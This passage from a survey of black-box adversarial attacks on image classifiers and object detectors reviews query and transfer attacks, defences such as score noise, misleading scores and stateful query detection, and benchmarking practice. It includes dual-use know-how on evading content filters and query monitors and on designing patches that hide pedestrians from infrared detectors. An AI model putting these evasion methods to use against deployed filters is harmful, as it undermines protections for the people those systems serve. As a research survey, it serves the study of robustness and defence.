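Attacks with full access to Faster R-CNN reduced its mAP to between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.21 for PRFA. However, their images transferred poorly to YOLOv3, whose mAP was still at least 0.40. Images that PRFA had made against Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 0.22. PRFA's direct attack on YOLOv3 lowered it only to 0.24, which suggests that the direct search often stopped at a poor solution.

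### GARSDC

In *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022), several of PRFA's developers changed both the objective and the starting point. Their attack, GARSDC, is designed to produce fewer correct boxes and more false ones. If suppressing one box exposes another, a false box in the same place can keep the second from becoming a correct detection. The two parts of the objective have equal weight, and both use a margin of the kind Carlini and Wagner introduced.

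The attack combines surrogates with genetic search:

1. Make one perturbation with the gradients of Faster R-CNN and another with those of SSD, an older single-pass detector. These two perturbations form the starting population.
2. Choose a random patch of the image and divide it into four parts.
3. For each part, compare the two perturbations by their effect on the boxes that overlap it. Copy features from the better perturbation to the worse one and add random mutations.
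4. Combine the best parts and query the target. Repeat with new patches, which become smaller as the attack goes on.

An attacker can compare parts of a perturbation using the positions of the boxes a detector returns. If a patch on the left affects only a box on the left, the attacker can credit that patch with the change. A classifier gives one margin for the whole image, so an attacker can't tell which part of the perturbation helped.

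The next test used part of COCO, the same L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries per image.

| Detector | mAP: no attack | PRFA | GARSDC | Mean queries: PRFA | GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3,500 | 1,837 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3,395 | 3,106 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 3,570 | 1,838 |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3,697 | 2,817 |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 3,220 | 2,691 |
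| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 3,925 | 2,938 |

On average, GARSDC's mAP was about 0.12 lower than PRFA's, and GARSDC used about 1,000 (roughly 28%) fewer queries. The paper's abstract describes this reduction as "about 1000 times", which wrongly implies a factor of 1,000.

Unlike PRFA, GARSDC also had the advantage of starting from perturbations made on surrogates. When Liang and colleagues gave PRFA a starting perturbation from one surrogate, GFL's mAP under attack fell from 0.31 to 0.21. Changing only PRFA's objective lowered it to 0.27. Most of GARSDC's gain on GFL could therefore come from transfer. On YOLOX, whose design differs more from the surrogates', one starting perturbation didn't help PRFA, while the new objective lowered the mAP from 0.31 to 0.28. GARSDC lowered YOLOX's mAP to 0.31 with one surrogate's perturbation and 0.23 with both, so a varied starting population mattered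 there.

### Using the rest of the scene

Transfer attacks on detectors face a further difficulty, because the label a detector gives one object often depends on the objects around it. It may be harder to make a detector label a car on a motorway as a boat than as a truck. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) planned their attacks around which objects tend to occur together and their usual relative positions and sizes. This raised the success rate of targeted mislabeling by up to 20 percentage points over earlier methods on COCO and VOC, a similar collection with 20 classes.

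The attacker can try several such plans in turn, using one query for each. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) compared five of these attempts with an extension of BASES, an attack that adjusts the weight it gives each surrogate classifier based on the target's outputs.

BASES needed a correction before it worked well on detectors. Different detectors use different loss functions, and YOLOv3's loss for a targeted attack was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights, the attack therefore concentrated on YOLOv3. It succeeded on that surrogate for 91.5% of images but on Faster R-CNN for only 27.9%. The correction gives surrogate i the weight

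αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ),

where Lᵢ is its loss and N the number of surrogates. If two losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so both surrogates contribute 30.5 to the total. The attacker then adjusts the weights with queries, as in BASES.

The tests used 500 VOC pictures with two to six objects each, an L-infinity limit of 10/255 (about 0.04) and at most five queries. An attack succeeded if the target detector reported the chosen label in the object's place with an IoU above 0.3. The detector hadn't reported this label anywhere in the original picture.

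| Target | Context plans | BASES | Balanced weights and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 22.6% | 24.3% | 53.2% |
| Libra R-CNN | 20.4% | 28.0% | 56.6% |
| FoveaBox | 33.6% | 22.4% | 47.2% |
| FreeAnchor | 39.2% | 31.0% | 57.4% |
| DETR | 20.2% | 15.4% | 29.0% |

The context plans did better than uncorrected BASES on three targets, but balancing the losses helped more than using context did. An attacker could probably combine the two, since the context plans choose what the detector should report and balancing improves how the attack produces that output. The success rates are far below those of BASES on ImageNet classifiers, although BASES had 20 surrogates there.

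An attacker who isn't aiming for a specific label may not need a surrogate detector. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that perturbations made for image classifiers could also disrupt YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

### Transformer detectors

DETR was the hardest target in the last table and the only one built around a transformer, an architecture that uses a mechanism called attention to relate every part of the image to every other part. Transformer detectors of this kind predict a set of objects directly, without non-maximum suppression. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) argues that attacks designed for convolutional detectors are much less effective against them because these detectors lack the region proposals and template boxes that the attacks exploit. It also cites evidence that adversarial examples transfer easily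 between versions of DETR but poorly from DETR to Faster R-CNN. A surrogate's architecture therefore seems to matter more here than it did among convolutional networks. The paper's own attack disrupts attention directly and is not a query attack.

*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) tested query attacks on YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, a transformer detector designed for speed. It tested each attack goal separately instead of measuring mAP, and allowed up to 3,500 iterations under an L2 limit. The table gives Square Attack's success rates.

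| Goal | YOLOv11, one object | YOLOv11, several objects | RT-DETR, one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a detection | 27.7% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Change its label | 5.4% | 0.6% | Under 3% |
| Add a detection | 79.2% | 17.3% | 93.9% |

Adding a false object was by far the easiest goal, even on RT-DETR. An attacker can succeed with a false box anywhere in the picture, but to remove an object has to defeat every candidate detection that covers it. RT-DETR doesn't use non-maximum suppression, so that can't explain its resistance to removal. The researchers' main text describes the results for pictures with several objects as similar to those for pictures with one, but their figures show a large fall in all three success rates on YOLOv11.

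Square Attack also outperformed PRFA for every goal on YOLOv11 when images contained one object. PRFA removed 17.7% of detections and changed only 0.2% of labels. These results conflict with PRFA's earlier advantage on Faster R-CNN, but those tests used an L-infinity limit and images that often contained many objects, so the advantage may not extend beyond those conditions.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues also introduced BlackCAtt, which first looks for a small set of pixels that produce the same detection when the rest of the image is masked. On YOLOv11, about 62% of these sets extended beyond the object's box, so changing part of the background could make the detector miss an object. One version needs only the detector's boxes and labels. When visible change was limited, BlackCAtt's variants removed up to about 33% of detections on YOLOv11, compared with 10% for noise placed around the edges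 of the box.

Restricting Square Attack to these pixels greatly reduced the area it changed, making the perturbation harder to notice, and lowered the share of detections it removed only from 27.7% to 24.0%. But finding the pixels takes about 2,125 queries per picture, while the unrestricted attack averaged 274, so the method uses more queries unless the attacker reuses the pixels for several attacks on the same picture.

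A detector's many outputs can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) describes an attack that tests candidate objects across a grid of positions. The attacker learns how the detector responds in every cell from one query, rather than testing each position separately.

These comparisons used publicly available detectors that researchers can run themselves, so the results are weak evidence about commercial detection services. Price would be a minor obstacle to attacking such a service, since PRFA's average of 3,331 queries on Faster R-CNN would cost about $5 at the $1.50 per thousand queries that Google charged for image labels.

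### Patches optimised through queries

All the attacks described so far change digital images, where the attacker controls every pixel value. A physical patch is usually visible and has to work at different distances and angles. A perturbation limit of 0.05 per pixel value is of little use for a patch, because printing and photographing a pattern can change its colours by more than that.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) uses queries to design a patch that hides pedestrians from infrared detectors. The patch consists of curved blocks, and the attacker searches over the shape of their edges and which blocks to include, which involves far fewer values than an image has pixels. For each design, the attacker applies the patch to images under varying conditions, queries the detector and averages its confidence that a person is present.

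The search method is particle swarm optimisation, which needs confidence scores but no gradients. Each particle is a complete patch design with a position θ, the list of its settings, and a velocity v. In the standard form of the method, each round updates them by

v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − θ) + c₂r₂(g − θ), then θ ← θ + v,

where p is the best design that this particle has tried, g is the best that any particle has tried, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and ω, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each part. Suppose one setting is 4, the particle's own best value is 5 and the swarm's best is 8. If the particle starts at rest and both c₁r₁ and c₂r₂ equal 0.5, its velocity becomes 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the setting moves to 6.5.

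This search uses digital images with simulated changes in viewing conditions. Low average confidence on these images doesn't guarantee that the finished patch will hide a person from a real infrared camera, because the patch's material may not reproduce the simulated temperatures. Testing that requires making the patch and recording people wearing it.

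## 2018 to 2026: defences that disturb or monitor queries

The operator of a hosted model decides what each answer contains and can refuse to answer. Most defences against query attacks therefore change what the attacker receives and leave the model as it is. The adversarial examples remain, as with gradient masking, so an attacker who finds another way to search for them can still succeed.

### Hiding and rounding scores

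The simplest defence is to return only the label and hide the scores. On a ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries with scores, and ADBA-md needed 273 with only labels. The two tests used different images, but they suggest that an untargeted attack needs about 25 times as many queries when the scores are hidden. At Google's price, 273 queries still cost only 41 cents. Hiding the scores hinders targeted attacks more, since even HopSkipJump had not matched the full-access attack on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

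Hiding scores also affects honest users. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argues that services have to return confidence scores so that users know when the model is likely to be wrong.

Rounding the reported scores hides the effect of very small changes to an image, but an attacker can make larger changes or average the scores of many slightly different copies. If a service reports two decimal places and the copies' true scores vary by about 0.01 around 0.534, the reported scores range from 0.52 to 0.55 and their average is close to 0.534. The attacker needs more queries but can still recover the information.

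### Random noise

Noise has a similar effect. Suppose a change to the image lowers a score by 0.001, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. If the attacker averages n answers for each of the two images, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

0.01 × √(2/n),

which equals 0.001 when n is 200. The attacker needs 200 queries on each side instead of one, and even then identifies the better image only about 84% of the time. With one query on each side, the figure is 53%.

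Larger steps reduce the number of queries needed. If a step changes the score by 0.01, two queries on each side are as reliable as 200 were before. NES also tolerates many wrong comparisons, but random search is more sensitive to them because it keeps the lowest margin measured so far. If noise makes a margin of 0.30 look like 0.28, the attack will usually reject a real improvement to 0.29. The attacker can correct this by querying the current image again.

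Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added a little noise to each input before classifying it. They reported that this neutralised most query attacks and hardly affected accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that such results overestimate small noise, because an attacker who knows about it can take larger steps. In their analysis, protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's step μ. For attacks that estimate gradients, they proved an upper bound on the number of queries that grows in proportion to

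(ν/μ + 0.71)².

Compared with no noise, the bound is about 6 times as high when ν equals μ and about 860 times as high when ν is 20 times μ. It limits the worst case and doesn't predict how many queries a real attack needs. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01. Attackers can raise μ only so far, because larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

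Qin and colleagues also let attackers repeat each query and average the answers. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging ten answers reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 35% to 17%. NES's failure rate rose from 76% to 78% because the repeats left fewer queries for steps. When the researchers tuned the step size and the number of repeats to favour the attacker, NES failed on 24.5% of images on a ResNet-50 and Square Attack failed on 10.1%. The noise in that test lowered the network's accuracy on unattacked images from 74.9% to 73.0%.

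Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added the noise to the network's intermediate layers instead of its input. They report better resistance to both score-based and label-only attacks, with little effect on accuracy.

### Misleading scores

Random noise harms honest users and attackers alike. Chen, Huang and colleagues instead changed the scores in a systematic way, so that an attacker who follows them moves in the wrong direction. Their defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), takes the finished logits and computes the margin between the two largest. It divides the possible margins into intervals of width 6 and reverses the order within each interval. If l is the true margin and c the centre of its interval, the simplest version reports

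c − (l − c).

In the interval from 0 to 6, the defence reflects margins about the centre, 3, so it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 2 as 4. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 2 therefore sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 4, and undoes the change. The reported margin stays positive, so the label doesn't change.

By itself, this rule would badly distort the confidence. With two classes, a logit margin of 5 gives 99.3% confidence, while a margin of 1 gives 73.1%. AAA searches for logits that approximate both the misleading margin and a calibrated top score, meaning one that matches how often the model is right. On CIFAR-10, the scores it returned were better calibrated than the originals, and it added about 0.15 milliseconds per image.

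The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network under Square Attack, with an L-infinity limit of about 0.03.

| Defence | No attack | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 91.1% | 60.8% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.3% | 67.4% |
| AAA | 94.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% |

An attacker who guesses how the defence works can do better. When Square Attack kept the changes that appeared to make it less successful, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen, Huang and colleagues then replaced the sudden jumps between intervals with a smooth wave, and accuracy stayed above 76% under both of their adaptive attacks. These tests used only 100 queries and attacks that the defence's developers designed, so they are weak evidence of how well the defence would resist a determined attacker. QueryNet, an attack that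 trains surrogates on the target's answers, reduced accuracy to about 50% even without adapting to the defence.

AAA hardly moves the decision boundary, and its paper acknowledges that the defence gives no protection against label-only or transfer attacks. An attacker can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump. AAA therefore removes much of the advantage that scores give an attacker, while still letting honest users see them.

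Researchers continue to propose defences against score-based attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) randomly rescales the logits without changing the predicted label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is designed to resist attackers who adapt to the defence, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) aims to mislead the attacker about which direction to search.

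### PopSkipJump

Noise that sometimes changes the label also disrupts label-only attacks, at least those designed for consistent answers. HopSkipJump's binary search is especially sensitive because one wrong answer can send it to the wrong half of the line. If 5% of answers are wrong, a 26-query search has a 74% chance of at least one wrong answer.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, redesigned the attack for such targets. Their version replaces the binary search as follows:

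1. Assume that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the current image and the original. The curve's centre, its steepness and a general error rate are unknown.
2. Query the point whose answer should reveal most about these three numbers, and update the estimates.
3. Stop when further queries would save fewer queries in the next step than they cost.
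4. Use the estimates to calculate how many random steps the gradient estimate needs to be as accurate as it would be without noise.

The last calculation shows why a few wrong labels offer little protection. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, regardless of the input, the number of random steps grows by a factor of

1/(1 − 2ε)².

An error rate of 5% requires only 23% more steps, and one of 10% requires 56% more. The number of steps increases 25-fold only at an error rate of 40%, which would make the service useless to its customers.

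The researchers tested this on handwritten digits by changing labels at random. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original image to the decision boundary in the direction the attack found, divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

| Changed labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
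| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Taking the majority of three answers helped HopSkipJump, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. PopSkipJump's perturbations also stayed nearly the same size when the target added noise to its inputs, cropped them at random or randomly switched off parts of the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that such defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. The defences do increase the number of queries needed, and PopSkipJump sometimes needed a million when the noise was strong. The tests covered only small images, but they show that HopSkipJump's failure on a noisy target is not evidence that the target is robust.

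### Stateful detection

A query attack sends many nearly identical images, which most customers have no reason to do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this pattern. Their approach, stateful detection, compares each query with earlier ones instead of judging it alone:

1. Convert each query into a list of 256 numbers with a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar lists, even after a small rotation or a change in brightness.
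2. Find the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, and average their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, close the account and delete its stored queries.

The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would trigger it when submitted in random order. They then ran targeted label-only attacks and counted how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. In the disguised attacks, a separate network altered every query to make it look different to the detector while keeping its label.

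| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Boundary Attack, disguised | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| NES, disguised | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The unmodified attacks lost an account about every 51 queries, which is the fastest the detector can work because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Disguised NES lost one about every 138 queries. With plain L2 distance in place of the trained network, disguised NES lost only 12 accounts, so recognising altered copies of a picture matters a great deal.

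Google Cloud Vision allowed each user 1,800 queries per minute at the time, and storing 100 hours of queries at that rate would take only 5.5 gigabytes. An attacker who waited for the stored queries to expire before each of the 97 detections would need over a year.

False positives are a greater concern. A service that receives a million legitimate queries a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each false alarm would close an account. The true rate could be higher, because the estimate assumes that the pictures are unrelated. Someone who uploads successive video frames could be mistaken for an attacker.

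### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared queries across all accounts and rejected suspicious ones without closing any account. For each query, the system computes a fingerprint, a short summary that barely changes when the picture changes slightly:

1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale with steps of 50 brightness levels, which erases many small changes.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet and handwritten digits).
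3. Combine each run with a secret number and apply a hash function, which turns it into an unpredictable number.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint, and reject the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, or 0.7% of them, so the fingerprint usually stays the same. The attacker doesn't know the secret number, so they can't work out which runs produced the 50 highest hashes.

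In tests of five attacks on four image sets, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It flagged 95% to 100% of the queries in each attack except the Boundary Attack, where it flagged 62% to 95%. It usually detected an attack within seven queries, and its false positive rate was below 0.1%. When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, although some attacks usually failed to finish within that limit even without a defence.

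In the same test on CIFAR-10, Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector flagged less than 2% of queries, and persistent attackers with many accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The detection rate is low mainly because the detector deletes its stored queries after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. Blacklight doesn't need to delete its stored fingerprints as often because their number hardly affects its search time. It uses about 2 gigabytes per million queries, roughly four times as much as the earlier detector.

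Blacklight also has to clear its storage from time to time. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next daily reset, but the fastest attack would then take about three years on CIFAR-10.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Both groups of researchers tested adaptive attacks and considered their defences robust, but one Blacklight result already gave reason for doubt. An NES attack that shifted each CIFAR-10 query slightly still found an adversarial example every time. Li, Shan and colleagues counted these attacks as detected because Blacklight had flagged each one at some point, but they did not report what share of the altered queries Blacklight would have rejected.

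*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng et al., 2023) presented OARS, a general way to strengthen query attacks against such detectors. The attacker uses information gained about the detector to adjust the attack's queries. In a simplified example, a detector rejects any query within a distance of 2 of an earlier one. The attacker sends pairs of harmless pictures that are 4, 1 and 2.5 apart, and only the second pair causes a rejection. The attacker now knows that a spacing of 2.5 is safe and can choose step sizes and random directions accordingly. Lowd and Meek searched for a spam filter's threshold in a similar way, but here the target is the detector.

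OARS clearly outperformed both ordinary attacks and disguised queries against four detectors, including Blacklight and the original 2019 detector. Feng and colleagues also tried several changes to the detectors, but the attacks' success rates remained high. The claims that these detectors withstand adaptive attackers therefore no longer hold, though the detectors can still stop someone who runs a published attack without changing it.

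Stricter thresholds force attackers to space their queries further apart but also reject more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rate a stateful defence can reach at a given false-positive rate. In Blacklight's tests, lowering the required number of matching hashes from 25 to 15 helped it detect attacks with larger perturbations but raised the false-positive rate to 0.74%.

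*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a newer detector and reports that OARS can get past it only by adding a lot of visible noise. The paper argues that this defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack, but the noise may not matter to someone evading a content filter.

### When flagged queries cost more

The operator of a content filter may also suspend accounts that upload pictures the filter recognises as forbidden, which doesn't require comparing queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) points out that flagged queries therefore harm an attacker more than others do, and that the total number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's efficiency.

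Binary search shows the difference. Suppose an attacker is searching for the boundary among 1,000 positions between a permitted picture and a forbidden one, and loses a $1 account for each flagged query.

| Method | Queries | Flagged | Cost at $1.50 per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | About 5 | About $5 |
| Steps of 32 from the permitted side, then steps of 1 | At most 63 | At most 2 | At most $2.10 |
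| Steps of 1 from the permitted side | At most 1,000 | 1 | At most $2.50 |

Binary search needs the fewest queries but has the most flagged. Attacks that start from the forbidden picture, such as Square Attack, also draw many flags, because the filter flags every query until the last. HopSkipJump works at the decision boundary, so the filter flags about half of its random steps.

A stateful detector's penalty can also change the ranking of attacks. In Chen, Carlini and Wagner's tests, disguised NES succeeded in 76% of runs. Assuming its failed runs used as many queries and accounts as its successful ones, it needed about 17,600 queries and 128 accounts per success. The unmodified Boundary Attack needed fewer queries (14,720) but more accounts (288).

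### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model itself. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the designers look for weights w that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(w, x + δ), over all perturbations δ within the limit ε,

where L is the loss. For each group of training images, they run projected gradient descent to find perturbations that raise the loss, and then adjust the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. This moves the decision boundary away from the training images. If no perturbation within the limit changes an image's label, no query attack can succeed on that image within the limit, whatever feedback it receives.

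The method can be combined with defences that disturb the model's outputs. Qin and colleagues tested both on ImageNet against attacks tuned to the noise. Each attack was limited to an L-infinity perturbation of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. Higher attack failure rates mean better protection.

| Defence of a ResNet-50 | Accuracy without attack | NES failures | SignHunter failures | Square Attack failures |
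|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Random noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 31.4% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 28.9% | 15.9% |
| Both, with stronger noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 63.2% | 38.6% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by over 13 percentage points, and Square Attack still succeeded on most images. Combining adversarial training with noise worked better than either defence alone, partly because the adversarially trained network tolerated stronger noise.

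Adversarial training also protects less well outside the limit used in training. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' test, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 67.4% accuracy after 2,500 queries under the L-infinity limit of about 0.03. With an L2 limit of 2.5, which allows a typical change of 0.045 per pixel value, its accuracy fell to 25.2%.

Adversarial training can help against transfer attacks, which monitoring can't detect because the attacker sends only the finished image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their detector with a version of adversarial training that uses examples made on several other networks. Images made with the fast gradient sign method on a surrogate fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network 73.8% of the time and the retrained one 14.4% of the time. The retrained network misclassified 14.6% of unaltered images, compared with 7.8% for the ordinary network,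 so the attack was no more effective against it than sending unaltered images.

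## 2020 to 2026: comparing attacks on equal terms

Researchers usually rank attacks by success rate and number of queries, but both depend on test conditions. The distance limit alone can greatly change the success rate. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested score-based attacks under L-infinity limits from 1 to 32 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. At a limit of 1, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32, NES succeeded on 79% and every other attack succeeded on 100%. Published ImageNet tests mostly use limits between these two.

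Image size matters too. When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to widths between 32 and 400 pixels, attacks were less successful on the smaller ones, as the arithmetic of linear models predicts. The choice of pictures matters less if there are enough of them. Across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attacks ranked in the same order, although the results for individual pictures varied widely.

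### Medians that leave out failures

Some images are hard for every attack. Zheng and colleagues found that these images tend to lie far from the decision boundary. An attack that fails on them can look faster than it is if researchers count queries only for its successes.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Image 2 | 200 | 150 |
| Image 3 | 300 | 250 |
| Image 4 | Failed | 2,000 |
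| Image 5 | Failed | 6,000 |
| Median, successes only | 200 | 250 |
| Median, failures counted as 10,000 | 300 | 250 |
| Mean, successes only | 200 | 1,696 |
| Mean, failures counted as 10,000 | 4,120 | 1,696 |

Attack B needs fewer queries than attack A on every image, but A has the lower median and a far lower mean if researchers leave out A's failures. If they count each failure as using the full query budget, B has the lower median and mean. They can also compare the attacks only on the images where both succeeded, which gives medians of 200 queries for A and 150 for B.

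Stopping rules cause a similar problem. Score-based attacks usually stop at their first success, but label-only attacks keep shrinking the perturbation, so researchers may report its final size instead of a success rate. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) gives the example of qFool, a label-only attack. Its developers compared its perturbations with the Boundary Attack's after the same number of queries, but reported no overall success rate.

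Mahmood and Rathbun surveyed 20 attacks from 2019 to 2021. They argue that a success rate is meaningful only together with its threat model (what the attacker knows and is allowed to change), and they specify the threat model behind each published result to show which results are comparable. They report that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues' surrogate attack used 0.3% of the target's training data, while a later version used between 1% and 100%. If the later version succeeds more often, the extra data may be the reason. Three of the 20 attacks don't limit L2 or L-infinity distance. CornerSearch minimises the number of changed pixels, ColorFool recolours parts of the picture, and Patch Attack covers part of it with a texture. Comparing their success rates with Square Attack's would therefore mean little.

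### What the attacker has to work with

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, classified 164 attacks on image classifiers by the attacker's resources:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, and if so, whether the target returns only labels, the top k scores or all scores
- whether the attacker's own data overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all
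- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

These criteria give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no attacks for half of them. Nobody had designed an attack for someone with plenty of data from a different source than the target's, such as a person using ImageNet photographs to attack a medical classifier. The researchers consider this perhaps the most realistic case.

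Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for models that return the top k scores, the partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues, although many commercial services return scores this way. Only targeted attacks need a special version for this setting. Suya and colleagues tried to build a better one by adapting Square Attack. Like the older attack, their version starts from a picture of the target class.

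When only the top class and its score were available, the adapted attack clearly outperformed the older one. But SignFlip, which randomly reverses the signs of parts of the perturbation and uses only labels, did better than both at most query budgets. Access to the score should never make the best available attack worse, because an attacker can always ignore it, so the two score-based attacks evidently used the score poorly.

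A comparison can also favor a new attack because that attack has more information. ODS-RGF, which takes its query directions from surrogates, needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with surrogates. Their hybrid makes an adversarial example on four surrogates, tries it on the target and runs Square Attack only if that example fails.

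| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid searches the same way as Square Attack, so its twentyfold reduction in queries comes from the surrogates. If the images left for Square Attack needed the usual average of 2,317 queries, the transferred examples must have fooled the target on about 95% of images. ODS-RGF's lead over Square Attack therefore didn't show that ODS-RGF was the better way to use surrogates.

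The ranking can change if computing time matters more than the number of queries, just as it can when flagged queries count more heavily. One label-only attack uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the target's earlier outputs and uses it to choose the next query. In an untargeted test on Inception v3 with up to 1,000 queries, it succeeded more often than RayS for the same number of queries, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same computing time. When the target returned all its scores, Square Attack beat a Bayesian attack on both measures.

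Computing time also affects comparisons of transfer attacks, because researchers often run them all for the same number of steps on the surrogates. Suya and colleagues found that one attack's targeted success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer. The attacker can't easily tell when to stop, because the examples fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before success on the target levelled off. Against one adversarially trained network, the success rate peaked after about ten steps.

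### BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues reduced these differences by running published attacks under common conditions. They tested 16 score-based, 13 label-only and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most attacks had both targeted and untargeted versions, and the query attacks had a perturbation limit of 0.03 in L-infinity norm or 3 in L2 norm. They allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks failed on every image with 10,000.

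Each evaluation tests one attack on one set of images, against one target, in one of these settings. Of the benchmark's 14,950 evaluations, 13,332 test transfer attacks and only 1,618 test query attacks. Its mean and median query counts leave out failed attempts, so they are informative only alongside the success rates.

MCG was the strongest score-based attack and CISA the strongest label-only attack, in both targeted and untargeted tests. Both use surrogates. Among random searches without surrogates, Square Attack did best with scores and RayS did best with labels. In the untargeted L-infinity test, random searches generally outperformed label-only attacks that estimate gradients. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding, which had been in doubt, that RayS beats HopSkipJump under an L-infinity limit.

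MCG (meta conditional generator) uses a network that produces a perturbation for each image. The attacker first adjusts this generator to the task, then trains a surrogate on the target's outputs, including those from earlier attacks, to match the target more closely. An existing query attack then uses the generator to attack the target, and the attacker uses the resulting images to improve the surrogate further. The number of queries MCG needs for one image may therefore depend on how many images the attacker has already attacked, whereas Square Attack starts afresh on each image.

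CISA, the customized iteration and sampling attack, begins with a transfer attack, following the surrogate's gradients to find an image that crosses the target's decision boundary with little noise. It then shrinks the remaining perturbation as far as it can by drawing random changes according to how sensitive the image is to noise, querying the target, and using the answers to adjust the size and spread of the next changes. In the benchmark, CISA's perturbations shrank faster than any other attack's during the first queries, as expected from a better starting image. Zheng and colleagues didn't give RayS the same starting image, so their results don't show how much of CISA's lead comes from its search.

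### Adversarially trained networks and newer designs

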